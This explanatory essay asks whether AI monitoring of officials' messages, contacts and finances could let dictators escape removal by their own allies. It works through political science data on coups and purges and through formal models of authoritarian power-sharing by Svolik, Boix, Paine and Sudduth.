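# Can AI surveillance end the ruling elite's power to remove a dictator?

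## What is power-sharing in a dictatorship, and who removes dictators?

Power-sharing in a dictatorship is an arrangement in which the ruler gives a group of allies an agreed share of government posts, income and decision-making. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik argues that dictators keep to such bargains mostly because their allies might otherwise remove them. Between 1946 and 2008, regime insiders brought down about twice as many dictators as crowds, assassins and foreign armies combined.

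Rulers can use AI to collect and interpret officials' messages, movements, contacts and finances, and to estimate which officials might turn against them. If this works well enough, allies may no longer be able to threaten the ruler, who may then have no reason to share power with them.

### Why a dictator needs allies

A dictator rules by controlling the people who control the means of coercion. In *Dictators Who Dominate*, McGovern (2016) argues that in any complex society those means lie with a great many people, since one person can't command the garrison outside the capital, run the prisons and collect the customs revenue. He quotes the economist Brendan O'Flaherty's phrase that dictators rule through "reliance rather than omnipotence". McGovern therefore finds the popular picture of dictatorship, in which one person commands and everyone else obeys, too simple. Some economic theory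 comes close to that picture, such as Mancur Olson's account of a "stationary bandit" who holds all the coercive power in a country and has only to work out how much to take from it.

Svolik calls the people a dictator relies on the ruling coalition. They support the dictator and, together with the dictator, hold enough power to keep the regime in place. In a military junta they are generals, in a communist state the top party officials, and in a monarchy often the ruler's relatives. "Allies", "insiders" and "elite" all refer to the members of the ruling coalition other than the dictator.

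Allies want money, and a good deal of the theory of dictatorship is about how rulers distribute it. Svolik puts more weight on power, and McGovern explains why. A ruler who cheats an ally of money makes the ally poorer, but a ruler who strips an ally of power also takes away the ally's ability to do anything about it later. In an invented example, a president keeps a defence minister's cut of an arms contract. The minister can still complain, and the president has to take the complaint seriously because the minister commands the tanks. If the president first moves the tanks under a separate command, the complaint no longer matters much. Because a share of power helps an ally hold the ruler to every other promise, taking it back changes the whole relationship.

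### Allies and the population are different problems

Svolik distinguishes two conflicts that every dictatorship has to manage. The first, the problem of authoritarian control, is between the regime and the masses it rules. The second, the problem of authoritarian power-sharing, is between the dictator and the elite who share in ruling.

The political scientists Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that a coup needs only a handful of people, while a revolt has to bring out tens of thousands. Protesters also usually lack weapons and access to the palace, whereas the ruler's allies may have both, along with a good idea of where the ruler will be on a given day.

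A ruler's answer to one problem can make the other worse. A dictator needs soldiers and secret police to hold down a hostile population, but those forces can also be used to overthrow the dictator. A ruler who breaks up the army to be safe from its generals may have nobody to send against mass protests.

The distinction matters for AI because the two uses are easy to confuse. Software that identifies faces at a demonstration or deletes critical posts helps control the population, while software that reads the interior minister's messages can affect power-sharing. A state could be very good at controlling the population and still have a ruler whose colleagues can vote out, arrest or kill him. In 1964, for example, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership removed him without an uprising.

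### How dictators lose office

Svolik collected data on how authoritarian leaders left power from 1946 to 2008. In that period, 316 leaders lost office by nonconstitutional means, a count that excludes natural deaths and regular procedures such as elections and term limits. He could classify 303 of these exits.

| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
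| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Even if one adds uprisings and public pressure together, the population accounts for 62 exits, about a fifth of the total.

Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, using the word for any forced removal by insiders, whether they are ministers or military officers. That breadth suits a question about ruling elites, but it makes the figure larger than it would be under a purely military definition. The 68 percent is a share of only the forced and irregular exits. By McGovern's reading of the same data, roughly two thirds of the period's dictators lost power by nonconstitutional means, which would mean that insiders removed somewhat under half of all dictators.

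The period matters more than either of these points. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, carried Svolik's data forward to 2012 and broke them down by date. In the 1960s and 1970s about half of all autocrats who lost power lost it through a coup. In the decade up to 2012 the figure was below 10 percent. Meanwhile the share who fell to revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4 to 12 percent, and reached one in four in 2010–2012, the years of the Arab uprisings. (These percentages are not directly comparable with Svolik's 68. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count every kind of exit, including deaths and elections, and define a coup as an illegal seizure of power by the military.)

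Much of the total for 1946–2008 comes from a period of frequent military coups that had largely ended by 2008. Allies probably still matter despite the decline in coups. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the decline partly to there being fewer military regimes, which made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and under 10 percent by the time they wrote. In such regimes, a coup is the ordinary way to change leaders. Another cause they give is that Western governments began to suspend aid after coups, which made coups less rewarding. Neither cause implies that the allies of a party boss or a civilian strongman have become weaker.

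Insiders also contribute to exits that are counted under other categories. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, note that visible splits in the elite often encourage protest in the first place, and that once mass protests are under way, security chiefs usually decide the outcome by refusing to protect the leader or by removing the leader themselves. Kazakhstan in January 2022 shows how hard it can be to classify an exit. Nursultan Nazarbayev had given up the presidency in 2019 but still held real power as chairman of the Security Council. When protests over fuel prices spread, an insider, his chosen successor Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, used the opportunity to force him out of that post and arrest his associates, including the intelligence chief.

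The same article extends the record to 2019. It covers 181 leaders of 123 regimes, excluding monarchies, who were in power at some point from 1992 onwards. Among leaders who had lasted twenty years or more, death in office was the most common exit, at 31 percent, while revolts removed 24 percent and coups only 10 percent. McGovern calculates from Svolik's data that only about one in ten dictators reached twenty years and that the median dictator lasted three and a half.

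Svolik argues that long-ruling dictators are safe because they have accumulated power over time, so the longer a dictator has ruled, the more likely it is that his allies can no longer remove him. Selection may also play a part, since dictators with weak or contented allies tend to last longer. If dictators become safe by taking power from their allies, a tool that speeds up this process could make many more of them safe. The tool would change less if the safe ones mostly had docile allies from the start.

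### What the newest counts add

The figures that run up to 2026 are for coups rather than for all leaders' exits. The largest of these datasets, the *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. Of these, 472 were successful coups, 408 were failed attempts and 281 were conspiracies that never reached an attempt. A little over half of the coups that were attempted succeeded.

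The 281 conspiracies make up nearly a quarter of all recorded events. Almost all of them date from before modern AI, so rulers have long been able to find some plots early without it. The count may be too low, because plotters who gave up quietly left no trace, or too high, because a ruler who wants an excuse to arrest a rival can invent a plot.

The totals also depend a good deal on judgement. The Cline Center added 94 events to its 2025 edition, and 66 of them came from cases that the political scientists Powell and Thyne had considered and rejected. Powell and Thyne require an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the executive, and they count it as a success only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Cline Center uses a broader definition and includes some events that rebels began. Both lists cover democracies as well as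 dictatorships, so neither can replace Svolik's table.

Coups have not died out since the low point that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz described. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, from December 2025, counted 11 successful military takeovers in Africa since 2020. In Madagascar that autumn, an elite army unit removed the president during a mass uprising, another case that could be counted as either a coup or a popular uprising.

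An attempt to remove Niger's ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, failed on 29 August 2026. Soldiers fought forces loyal to Tchiani, who had taken power in 2023, for several hours in the capital. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) called it the most significant challenge his regime had faced. According to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026), the mutineers were young soldiers, and Russian forces intervened. Young soldiers are hardly allies in Svolik's sense, since they have no agreed share of power to defend. A ruler who watches only the generals could miss an attempt like this one.

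### Contested and established rule

Svolik classifies dictatorships by whether allies can still credibly threaten to remove the ruler. In a contested autocracy they can, as in Argentina's military government of 1966–73, where coups toppled two of the three leaders. In an established autocracy, the ruler has gained so much power that the threat is no longer credible. The usual example is the Soviet Union in Joseph Stalin's later years.

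Stalin reached that position through purges, in which a ruler removes allies from their posts by dismissal, arrest or killing. In McGovern's account, he played the factions of the Communist Party against one another, turning first on Leon Trotsky's left wing and then on Nikolai Bukharin's right, and later destroyed much of the old revolutionary guard. He died in office in 1953. Khrushchev never reached the same position. He survived an attempt by rivals in the leadership to remove him in 1957, but lost power in 1964 in a palace coup, which is the removal of a ruler by people from the inner circle, the government or the security services.

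Under personalist rule, one person controls appointments, policy and the security services without restraint from a party, an army or a family. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz put Vladimir Putin's Russia in this class, but add that even personalist leaders do not rule alone, only with a smaller and more concentrated set of backers. Personalist rule differs from being impossible to remove, though the two often occur together because a ruler whom nobody can remove tends to take over appointments and commands. A ruler can hold all the formal powers and still be vulnerable to a palace coup.

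These categories also help interpret coup statistics. Coups may be rare because the ruler's allies are powerless, or because the ruler takes their threat seriously and keeps them satisfied, so they don't need to carry it out. The number of removals alone therefore can't show how strong the elite's check on a ruler is, and a future fall in coups would not prove that AI had ended that check.

### What the allies' threat depends on

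An ally who moves against a dictator alone will most likely end up in prison. The threat to remove him is credible only if several allies can act together, which requires them to confer and to trust one another. Both are hard in a dictatorship even without any technology. Insiders routinely display loyalty in public that they do not feel, a practice called preference falsification, so a discontented general cannot easily tell which colleagues are also discontented. To find out, someone has to speak first, and the listener can gain by reporting that person to the ruler.

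According to McGovern, a purge ruins its victims and also damages the networks of trust and influence among the remaining allies, which makes it much harder for them to coordinate against a ruler who breaks promises. But a purge also angers people who still have some power, and McGovern thinks the ruler accepts a higher risk of a coup in the short run in order to be safer later.

AI monitoring, the use of AI to collect and interpret insiders' messages, movements, contacts and finances, could also weaken the same networks. The ruler may be able to use records of who meets whom to find a group before its members have agreed on anything. Loyalty prediction uses the same data to estimate which insiders are likely to turn on the ruler, perhaps before they have spoken to anyone. If allies believe the system can do this, they may never discuss removing the ruler, even if it can't. The ruler would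 then get much of what Stalin got from his purges, possibly with fewer arrests and less warning to the people who could still stop it.

AI surveillance poses the greatest danger in contested autocracies, where the dictator's allies can still threaten to remove him. Under an established autocrat, they have mostly lost that power already, and AI could do little more than keep them from regaining it. The question is whether AI monitoring can turn a contested autocrat into an established one, given that he will need other people to run the monitoring systems, just as he needs them to command an army.

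## How does the threat of a coup restrain a dictator?

No court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies. A court strong enough to rule against the dictator would limit the powers that he and his allies want, so they have little reason to create one. If the dictator stops paying an ally, or gives the ally's ministry to a nephew, the only real penalty is to replace the dictator. Svolik tries to work out when the threat of removal is enough to make a dictator keep his word.

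### How a ruler takes power from allies

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) models a dictator who uses his position to gain power at his allies' expense, and allies who threaten a coup to stop him. The dictator might give a personal friend command of a garrison or move a budget into his own office. If he succeeds, he will be stronger and his allies weaker the next time he tries.

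The allies see these moves imperfectly. The appointment of a new garrison commander could be part of a power grab or just an ordinary promotion. If the allies staged a coup over every suspicious appointment, they would often risk their lives over nothing, but waiting for proof would let real power grabs succeed. A coup can also fail, and is more likely to do so the more power the ruler has already gathered. The ruler therefore has some reason to risk a power grab. After he succeeds several times, the allies can no longer remove him, and the contested autocracy has become an established one.

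Suppose a ruler needs four successful power grabs to be safe, and each attempt carries a one-in-five risk of removal (these numbers are invented). About 41 percent of rulers who try will get through all four. If the risk per attempt falls to one in ten, about 66 percent will. Because the risk compounds across attempts, a modest improvement in the odds of each one makes a large difference to how many rulers end up unchecked.

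A coup by the dictator's allies is most likely to work early, but that is also when each of his power grabs looks least alarming. *And Then There Was One!*, Svolik's (2012) chapter on the path to personal dictatorship, opens with Montesquieu's remark that monarchies decay when the prince "insensibly" deprives others of their privileges. The chapter's main case is Stalin, who began as a minor figure among more famous revolutionaries and overtook them only gradually.

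### When an ally joins a rebellion

A coup is much more likely to succeed if half the government joins than if a single general attempts it, so each ally has to guess what the others will do. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2009 draft), Boix and Svolik base their model of the ruler's bargain on this guess. They use "rebellion" for any attempt by allies to replace the dictator with a challenger.

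The model has a ruler and a large number of notables, people with local influence who matter little nationally on their own. The ruler holds a share λ of all the power in the country. A coalition needs a share κ, more than half, to govern. If λ is smaller than κ, the ruler has to recruit allies who together hold the difference:

μ = κ − λ

The ruler recruits only as many allies as his coalition needs, because he has to give something up for each one. If a coalition needs 0.6 of all power and the ruler holds 0.2, his allies must hold 0.4. The notables he leaves out hold the remaining 0.4.

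A challenger who wants to govern without the ruler also needs κ. The excluded notables bring 1 − κ, so the challenger still has to find κ − (1 − κ), or 2κ − 1, among the ruler's allies. As a fraction of all the allies, this is

ρ∗ = (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ)

In the example, the challenger has 0.4 from the excluded notables and needs another 0.2. The allies hold 0.4 between them, so half must desert. A ruler with little power of his own needs a large coalition, and a smaller fraction of it can bring him down.

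Next comes the individual ally's choice. An ally who stays loyal receives the ruler's pay, b, if the rebellion fails, and nothing if it succeeds. An ally who joins receives the challenger's reward, θ, if the rebellion succeeds, and θ minus a punishment r if it fails. (Boix and Svolik let the reward survive a failed rebellion because a defeated ally might, for instance, become second in command of an exiled opposition.)

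If everyone knew θ exactly, the model could not predict whether the allies would rebel when the reward was between 0 and b + r. Each ally would want to rebel if enough others did and stay loyal if they didn't, so the outcome would depend only on the allies' beliefs about one another. Boix and Svolik avoid this problem by assuming, realistically, that people discuss alternatives to a dictator in secret. Each ally therefore hears about the challenger's offer through private channels and forms a slightly different estimate of its value. The ally joins the challenger if that estimate is above a cutoff, s∗.

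To find the cutoff, consider an ally whose estimate falls exactly on it. This ally has no idea whether most colleagues have heard something better or something worse, so every proportion of rebels from none to all looks equally likely. The chance that too few will join is then simply ρ∗. Staying loyal is worth ρ∗b on average, and joining is worth s∗ − ρ∗r. At the cutoff the two are equal, which gives

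s∗ = ρ∗(r + b)

A ruler's allies need a better offer to join a rebellion if it requires more people, if the ruler pays them well, or if he punishes failure harshly. The formula adds pay and punishment together, so a ruler can replace one with the other. AI monitoring would mainly affect r, by making punishment more certain.

### When the ruler keeps his promise

The ruler promises his allies a share β of the regime's income for each unit of power they hold. If β = 1, allies who hold 0.4 of the power receive 0.4 of the income. In each period, the regime has an income of 1 with probability π; otherwise there is a crisis and no income to divide.

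Only the ruler sees how much revenue came in. An ally who receives nothing can't tell whether the treasury is empty or the ruler has kept the money, so in either case the allies start to consider the challenger's offer. A rebellion then succeeds with probability φ.

A ruler who cheats in a good period gains the allies' share, μβ, at once. He also runs a risk φ of losing everything he would have earned from staying in office. Write V for the value of that future and δ for his patience, meaning how much he values a payoff next period compared with the same payoff today, on a scale from 0 to 1. He keeps the bargain if

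φδV ≥ μβ

V depends on δ too, since a patient ruler puts more value on a long future in office, and it has to allow for the rebellions that an honest ruler will face in crises. Boix and Svolik work it out as V = π(1 − μβ)/(1 − δ[1 − φ(1 − π)]). Substituting this and solving for δ gives the condition for power-sharing:

δ ≥ μβ/(μβ + φ(π − μβ))

The same invented regime can serve as an example throughout.

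| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Share of power a coalition needs to govern | 0.6 |
| λ | Share of power the ruler holds | 0.2 |
| μ | Share of power his allies hold | 0.4 |
| β | Income promised per unit of allies' power | 1 |
| π | Chance of a good period | 0.9 |
| b | Pay for loyalty after a broken promise | 0 |
| r | Punishment for joining a failed rebellion | 1 |
| σ | How far a challenger's offer may lie above or below 1 | 3 |

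Half the allies must rebel, so ρ∗ = 0.5. The cutoff is s∗ = 0.5 × (1 + 0) = 0.5. A challenger's offer can be worth anything from −2 to 4, each value being equally likely, and if the allies' estimates differ only negligibly, the rebellion succeeds whenever the offer is worth more than 0.5. That covers 3.5 of the 6 units in the range, so φ = 3.5/6, or 0.58. If the cutoff lay below the whole range, a rebellion would always succeed, and if it lay above the range, it would always fail. (The 2009 draft prints these two extreme cases the wrong way round, which doesn't affect the example.)

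The required patience is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.58 × 0.5), which coincidentally is also 0.58. A ruler who values next period's income at least 58 percent as much as today's will pay his allies. A ruler who values it less, perhaps because he is ill or expects a foreign invasion, will take their share and risk a coup.

Nobody has measured φ for a real regime, and these values assume that challengers are often strong. Half of all possible offers are worth more than 1, enough that an unpaid ally would do better to rebel even knowing the rebellion would fail. In a country with few plausible challengers, φ would be lower and would depend more on r and on the number of allies who must join.

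The example also assumes that allies ignore challengers while the ruler pays them. If he does pay, b is 1 instead of 0, the cutoff rises to 1, and a rebellion would still succeed half the time. Paying them therefore lowers the success rate only from 0.58 to 0.50. The allies' habit of ignoring challengers is what protects an honest ruler, and no single ally gains by breaking it alone. Boix and Svolik argue that political facts, such as the distribution of power, matter more than shared expectations in deciding whether allies rebel. In this example, though, whether they rebel depends mostly on a shared expectation about when to start listening to challengers. This is closer to the economist Roger Myerson's view, that allies need a common signal to abandon a ruler, than Boix and Svolik suggest.

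### What councils add

So far, an honest ruler risks removal every time the money runs out. In the example, a crisis comes in one period out of ten, and the allies then remove him with probability 0.58, so he loses office in about 6 percent of periods despite having done nothing wrong. On average he lasts about seventeen periods. The allies can suffer too, since some of them may rebel over a genuine shortage and end up in prison.

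A governing council, a party committee or a legislature can help by letting the allies see the accounts. Boix and Svolik mention regular reviews of revenue and spending, and consultation on major policies. In their model such institutions reveal the regime's income completely. If the ruler tries to get round them, the allies notice that as well. They no longer need to rebel in a crisis, and the condition for power-sharing becomes

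δ ≥ μβ/(μβ + πφ(1 − μβ))

In the example, this is 0.56, down from 0.58. The fall is small because crises are rare in this regime. The ruler's gain is much larger. If his patience is 0.9, the value of his future in office under the formulas is about 3.5 without a council and 5.4 with one, or about 50% more. A dictator can therefore want a council for purely selfish reasons, even though it makes cheating harder.

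Most dictatorships have institutions of this general kind. Between 1950 and 1990, according to Boix and Svolik, 80 to 90 percent had at least one political party, and the share with a legislature fell below 60 percent only in the mid-1970s. They also find that leaders with such institutions stay in office longer and survive economic downturns better. Their favourable case is Mexico, which had more than fifty presidents in its first four decades of independence, roughly one every nine months. After the National Revolutionary Party, later known as the PRI, was founded in 1929, the country settled into peaceful handovers every six years.

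This evidence can't establish that the institutions caused the stability. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) stress in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* that institutions in dictatorships are products of the balance of power, which makes their separate effect hard to measure. For example, an evenly matched elite might produce both a working party and long-serving leaders.

### Why the Politburo did not restrain Stalin

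Accurate accounts are of little use to allies who can do nothing about what they read there. In the example, suppose the ruler's own share of power grows past 0.4. Everyone else in the country then holds less than the 0.6 that a coalition needs, so no challenger can govern without him, and φ drops to zero. The formula now requires a patience of 1, meaning a ruler who cares about the future exactly as much as the present, with or without a council. Until his share reaches 0.6 he still needs allies to govern, but the autocracy is already an established one. (Boix and Svolik confine their own analysis to rulers below the first of these limits.)

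Below that limit, a ruler's growing strength has two opposing effects on power-sharing, as Boix and Svolik acknowledge in a footnote. A larger fraction of his allies must join a rebellion, which is why their summary of the model says power-sharing gets harder. But he also needs fewer allies, so he has a smaller wage bill to steal. If his share rises from 0.2 to 0.3, ρ∗ rises to 0.67 and φ slips to 0.56, but the required patience falls from 0.58 to 0.47. It rises only if he still owes the original allies their original 0.4, and then only to 0.59. On these numbers, the restraint on the ruler barely weakens as he gains power, then disappears once he passes 0.4. That could make the danger hard for allies to recognise in time, and it matters for any technology, including AI, that might add to λ by doing work for which a ruler now needs people.

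The Politburo, the top decision-making body of the Soviet Communist Party, is Boix and Svolik's example of an institution that stopped working when power shifted. From 1919 until the purges of 1936–38, it was a forum for collective leadership, where members discussed the main decisions and mostly followed formal rules on membership, agenda and voting. After the purges the formal rules stayed essentially the same, but Stalin took the important decisions with an inner group of four to eight others, whom he admitted and dropped as he liked. He chose the agenda, time and place of their meetings. The group often met late at night and kept no records.

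Stalin's authority varied somewhat even after that, which allows a rough test. During the Second World War his associates had to run large parts of the state themselves and regained some independence. As soon as the war ended, he made a series of personal attacks on several of them. Between 1950 and 1952 his health declined and he was often away from Moscow. The leadership met without him as a bureau of the Council of Ministers 39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952. This body had clear membership rules, committees and set agendas. Boix and Svolik take the revival of procedure as a sign that power was more evenly spread among those present. A simpler explanation is that busy officials like regular meetings and could have them once Stalin was no longer summoning them at midnight. Both explanations imply that Stalin's dominance had kept procedure from working.

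Collective leadership returned after Stalin's death, and its members again had early warning when a leader was turning against them. Khrushchev's rivals saw him making more decisions alone and concluded that he was preparing to get rid of them. They tried to remove him in 1957 and failed, but they had noticed the danger while they still had enough support to act.

Boix and Svolik's statistical test of the same idea is weaker. They use the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War as stand-ins for shifts in the balance of power, and find that both are related to whether a country has a legislature, in the direction the model predicts. But the end of the Cold War changed much else, including what Western donors asked of the governments they supported.

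Gehlbach and colleagues find a similar limit in a different model, where a leader depends on two notables and an institution lets each notable see whether the leader has paid the other. The institution helps only leaders of intermediate strength. A very weak leader needs both supporters, so he pays both even without it. A very strong leader has nothing to fear, because each notable does best by supporting him whatever he has done to the other.

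### Sharing power also arms rivals

In Boix and Svolik's model, the ruler hands out income but the shares of power are fixed, so paying an ally does not make the ally stronger. Real rulers often share power by granting military commands, ministries and territory, which the recipients can use against them. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) builds its model around this risk, with a ruler who bargains with an opposition that is sometimes strong enough to revolt. The opposition in the model starts outside the government, but the argument applies to anyone a ruler brings in or promotes.

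For example, suppose a ruler and a rival are dividing spoils worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20 of that. The rival would win a fight 40 percent of the time, so fighting is worth 32 to the rival and 48 to the ruler. If the ruler could hand over 32, he would keep 68 and both sides would avoid the fight. But suppose the only lasting way to hand anything over is to make the rival defence minister, and the post raises the rival's chance of winning to 70 percent. The rival will then settle for no less than 56, which leaves the ruler 44. Fighting at once, while he is still stronger, is worth 48 to the ruler, so he does better to fight than to make the appointment.

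The ruler and his rival would both prefer some ways of sharing power to this fight, but they can't agree on one because the rival can't credibly promise not to use the new troops in a coup. Most theories of power-sharing focus on whether the ruler will keep his promises, and Paine points out that the people he shares power with also struggle to make credible promises.

Paine uses Chad to illustrate what the ruler fears. A 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main sides in a civil war and provided for a merged army. Before the armies merged, the defence minister turned his own troops on the government, and by 1982 he had won. Paine also cites evidence from across Africa that ethnic groups with posts in the central government launch coups more often, and succeed more often, than groups without them. Rulers seem to know this, since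 many keep the defence portfolio for themselves or give it only to members of their own party.

Gehlbach argues in a blog post that when holding office is very lucrative, a dictator shares little power, because any capable deputy will be tempted to seize it all. When rulers do appoint a deputy, they tend to pick someone of middling ability, who is useful but unlikely to succeed on his own. Gehlbach calls this the Molotov Principle, after Stalin's deputy.

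Paine's model poses a serious difficulty for the idea that a stronger threat from allies produces more power-sharing. In Boix and Svolik's condition, a higher φ always helps, because it makes cheating more dangerous. In Paine's model, a rival gets no share at all if having one would make him too dangerous. The two results are compatible if we distinguish the strength allies already have from the strength a new share would give them. For example, a ruler has to respect a general who already commands the capital's garrison, but he may try hard to avoid giving anyone that command.

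In Paine's account, giving rivals real power does not always backfire. Rulers who have agreed to share power can later reshuffle ministers, close parliament or cancel elections, and a rival with troops is better able to prevent this. Some deals hold only because the rival can defend them. But the rival could also use those troops to attack the ruler, who will accept the deal only if that threat doesn't worry him too much. So a ruler is often least willing to give allies the posts that would protect them best.

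### Why allies may not resist in time

Even allies who could remove a ruler sometimes fail to stop him from taking their power. When Vladimir Putin became president, he was surrounded by oligarchs, security officials and holdovers from Boris Yeltsin's government, many of whom had power of their own. He brought them under control over several years.

A large coalition of strong allies could restrain a ruler less than a small one, because each ally may hope that someone else will act. If one group of insiders forces the ruler to back down, the others become safer too, but those who moved against him bear the risk. A single powerful ally has nobody to wait for, while each of ten can reasonably hope that the other nine will confront him.

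Boix and Svolik's model leaves this temptation out, because in it, allies who stay loyal during a successful rebellion lose everything. If a new ruler instead let them keep benefits worth 0.5, the cutoff in the example would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the chance of a successful rebellion would fall from 0.58 to 0.54. This drop is small, but it would be larger where challengers are scarce or where new rulers usually leave most officials in their posts.

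The record of coup attempts since 1946 is consistent with such waiting. Officers have attempted fewer coups in dictatorships with strong ruling parties, and party figures have attempted fewer where the army was strong. Each group may have been waiting for the other to act, but it may also have feared that the other would side with the ruler, which would produce much the same pattern. Party figures have attempted somewhat more coups where the army relied on heavy armour, which makes a military coup slow and conspicuous. That fits waiting a little better than fear, since a party that can't expect the army to act has more reason to act itself.

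Allies may also hold back from removing a dictator because they fear being eliminated next. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors in which any group of insiders can eliminate the rest if it has more power than they do, and the survivors can then do the same to one another. Suppose five insiders have power of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. The first four have 22 together, enough to eliminate the fifth. But the three weakest, with 12 together, could then eliminate the insider with 10. He foresees this and refuses to join, and the other three are too weak to act without him. The strongest insider therefore stays safe, despite having less than half of the total power.

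Acemoglu and his co-authors compare the insider with a power of 10 to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's feared security chief, and Gehlbach and colleagues suggest Stalin as the one with 20. While Stalin lived, Beria needed him for protection from the others. Stalin died in March 1953, and his colleagues had removed Beria by the summer. The model is very stylised, since nobody can put a number on a Politburo member's power, but it explains how a ruler can be secure among people who could together overthrow him, as long as the strongest of them has the most to fear from his absence.

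Challengers also struggle to make credible promises. In selectorate theory, which Gehlbach and colleagues also review, a leader needs the support of a small winning coalition drawn from a larger pool of eligible people. Say the coalition has 10 members, the pool has 50 and the state's revenue is 100. A challenger can promise each supporter 10, but after winning he may replace them with others from the pool. Each supporter has only a one-in-five chance of keeping a place, so the promise is worth 2. The ruler can match it by paying each ally 2 and keep 80 for himself. Allies who are easy to replace therefore pose only a weak threat, even if they all know the ruler treats them badly.

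Rulers can deliberately make it harder for plotters to coordinate. Timoneda (2020) argues that in a crisis dictators often enlarge the ruling coalition with newcomers whom existing plotters will find it difficult to work with. If five members of a coalition of ten are plotting and the ruler adds five more, the plotters go from half the coalition to a third, and each new colleague they approach might report them. In Boix and Svolik's model, a large coalition makes a ruler vulnerable, but there the coalition is large because the ruler has little power of his own. Timoneda's rulers pay extra salaries to people they don't strictly need in order to make their allies unsure whom to trust.

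## When do dictators purge their allies, and what do purges achieve?

A purge can make a ruler safer in the long run, but it may provoke a coup first. A general who learns that he is being dismissed usually still commands his troops that day, and he may use them against the ruler. After Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief Pervez Musharraf in 1999, the army arrested Sharif and took over within 17 hours. Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, calls purging a double-edged sword for this reason.

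### Rulers purge when a coup is unlikely

One might expect rulers to purge most when they are in most danger. Koga, who now publishes under the name Jun Sudduth, argues the opposite. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, models a ruler and his allies over two periods. The allies' chance of removing him is p₁ now, and would be p₂ later if he left them alone. A purge of size c divides their later chance by 1 + c. It takes time to work, because dismissed officers keep some influence over their former subordinates at first. The allies compare their chance now with their chance later, and they let the purge go ahead if

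p₂/(1 + c) ≥ p₁

The largest purge they will accept is therefore

c = p₂/p₁ − 1

Suppose the allies are badly divided this year, so that a coup has a 20 percent chance of success, and they expect that chance to recover to 50 percent next year (these numbers are invented). The ruler can prolong their weakness with a purge that sets c at 1.5, which keeps next year's chance at 20 percent. The allies put up with this because a coup now would be no more likely to succeed than one next year.

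The ruler gains from a purge because weaker allies will accept a smaller share. Next year he has to offer them at least what they could expect from a coup. If winning a coup is worth 0.8 of everything the regime can share out, he must offer 0.40 without the purge and only 0.16 with it. He will purge if he would lose less than the difference, 0.24, by doing so.

In Svolik's theory, rulers get away with power grabs because their allies can't be sure that what they saw was a power grab. Sudduth objects that most purges are public. Kim Jong Un, for example, dismissed his powerful uncle in front of a party meeting in 2013. Each theory may be right about a different kind of move, since a ruler can shift a budget quietly but can hardly hide the dismissal of a defence minister.

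To test the theory, Sudduth searched news reports for purges of officers and security ministers under 438 leaders in 111 dictatorships between 1969 and 2003. Rulers carried out purges in 320 of some 3,200 years of rule. The main test compared rulers who took power in a coup with other dictators. A ruler who has just taken power this way has shown that enough armed men support him to bring down a government, so for a while few officers will join a coup against him. At the start of their rule, these leaders' odds of falling to a coup were roughly a third of other dictators' odds, and their odds of carrying out a purge were about three times as high. The difference in coup risk faded after about three years and the difference in purges after about six.

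These purges were not simply revenge on the losing side. Sudduth leaves out officers who fought the new ruler during the coup, and the pattern remains when friends of the old government are left out too. Nor is the pattern probably explained by coup leaders being more inclined to purge, since one would expect such rulers to keep purging at the same rate.

Sudduth also compares each country with itself over time. The odds of a purge rose by roughly 8 to 11 percent for each percentage point that the estimated risk of a successful coup fell below the country's usual level. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because Sudduth estimates the risk partly from whether the ruler took power in a coup and how long ago, which the main test already examined.

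Purges seem to make rulers safer, but only modestly. Sudduth (2026) reports in *Double-Edged Swords* that a military purge within the past three years reduces the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the leader by nearly 13 percent. The purge itself may not account for all of this reduction. If rulers purge when their allies are already weak, they would have been fairly safe anyway.

### After a failed coup

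A ruler who survives a coup attempt gets a similar opportunity. In Sudduth's data, these rulers had about twice the odds of carrying out a purge. They also tend to take control of much more of the regime.

The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz score dictatorships from 0 to 1 by how far one person controls them. Their eight indicators include whether the ruler personally controls the security services, has a guard loyal only to him, and chooses the ruling party's executive committee. Across 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, a dictator's score rose by an average of 0.06 in a year when he survived a coup attempt, compared with 0.009 in a year without an attempt. Scores fell slightly in the years before a failed coup, then rose from about 0.37 to 0.50 in the two years after it.

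| Ruler | Failed coup | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houari Boumédiène, Algeria | 1967 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Siaka Stevens, Sierra Leone | 1971 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, Iraq | 1973 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Mathieu Kérékou, Benin | 1975 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

In Algeria, a purge provoked a coup attempt whose failure helped the ruler. Boumédiène governed with a council made up mostly of officers, and Colonel Tahar Zbiri's faction had come to outnumber his own on it. He stopped convening the council in 1967, and that December he dismissed or reassigned five of its members. Within days Zbiri sent tanks towards the capital, but loyal gendarmes and air force units drove them back. Boumédiène then abolished the army's general staff and took command himself.

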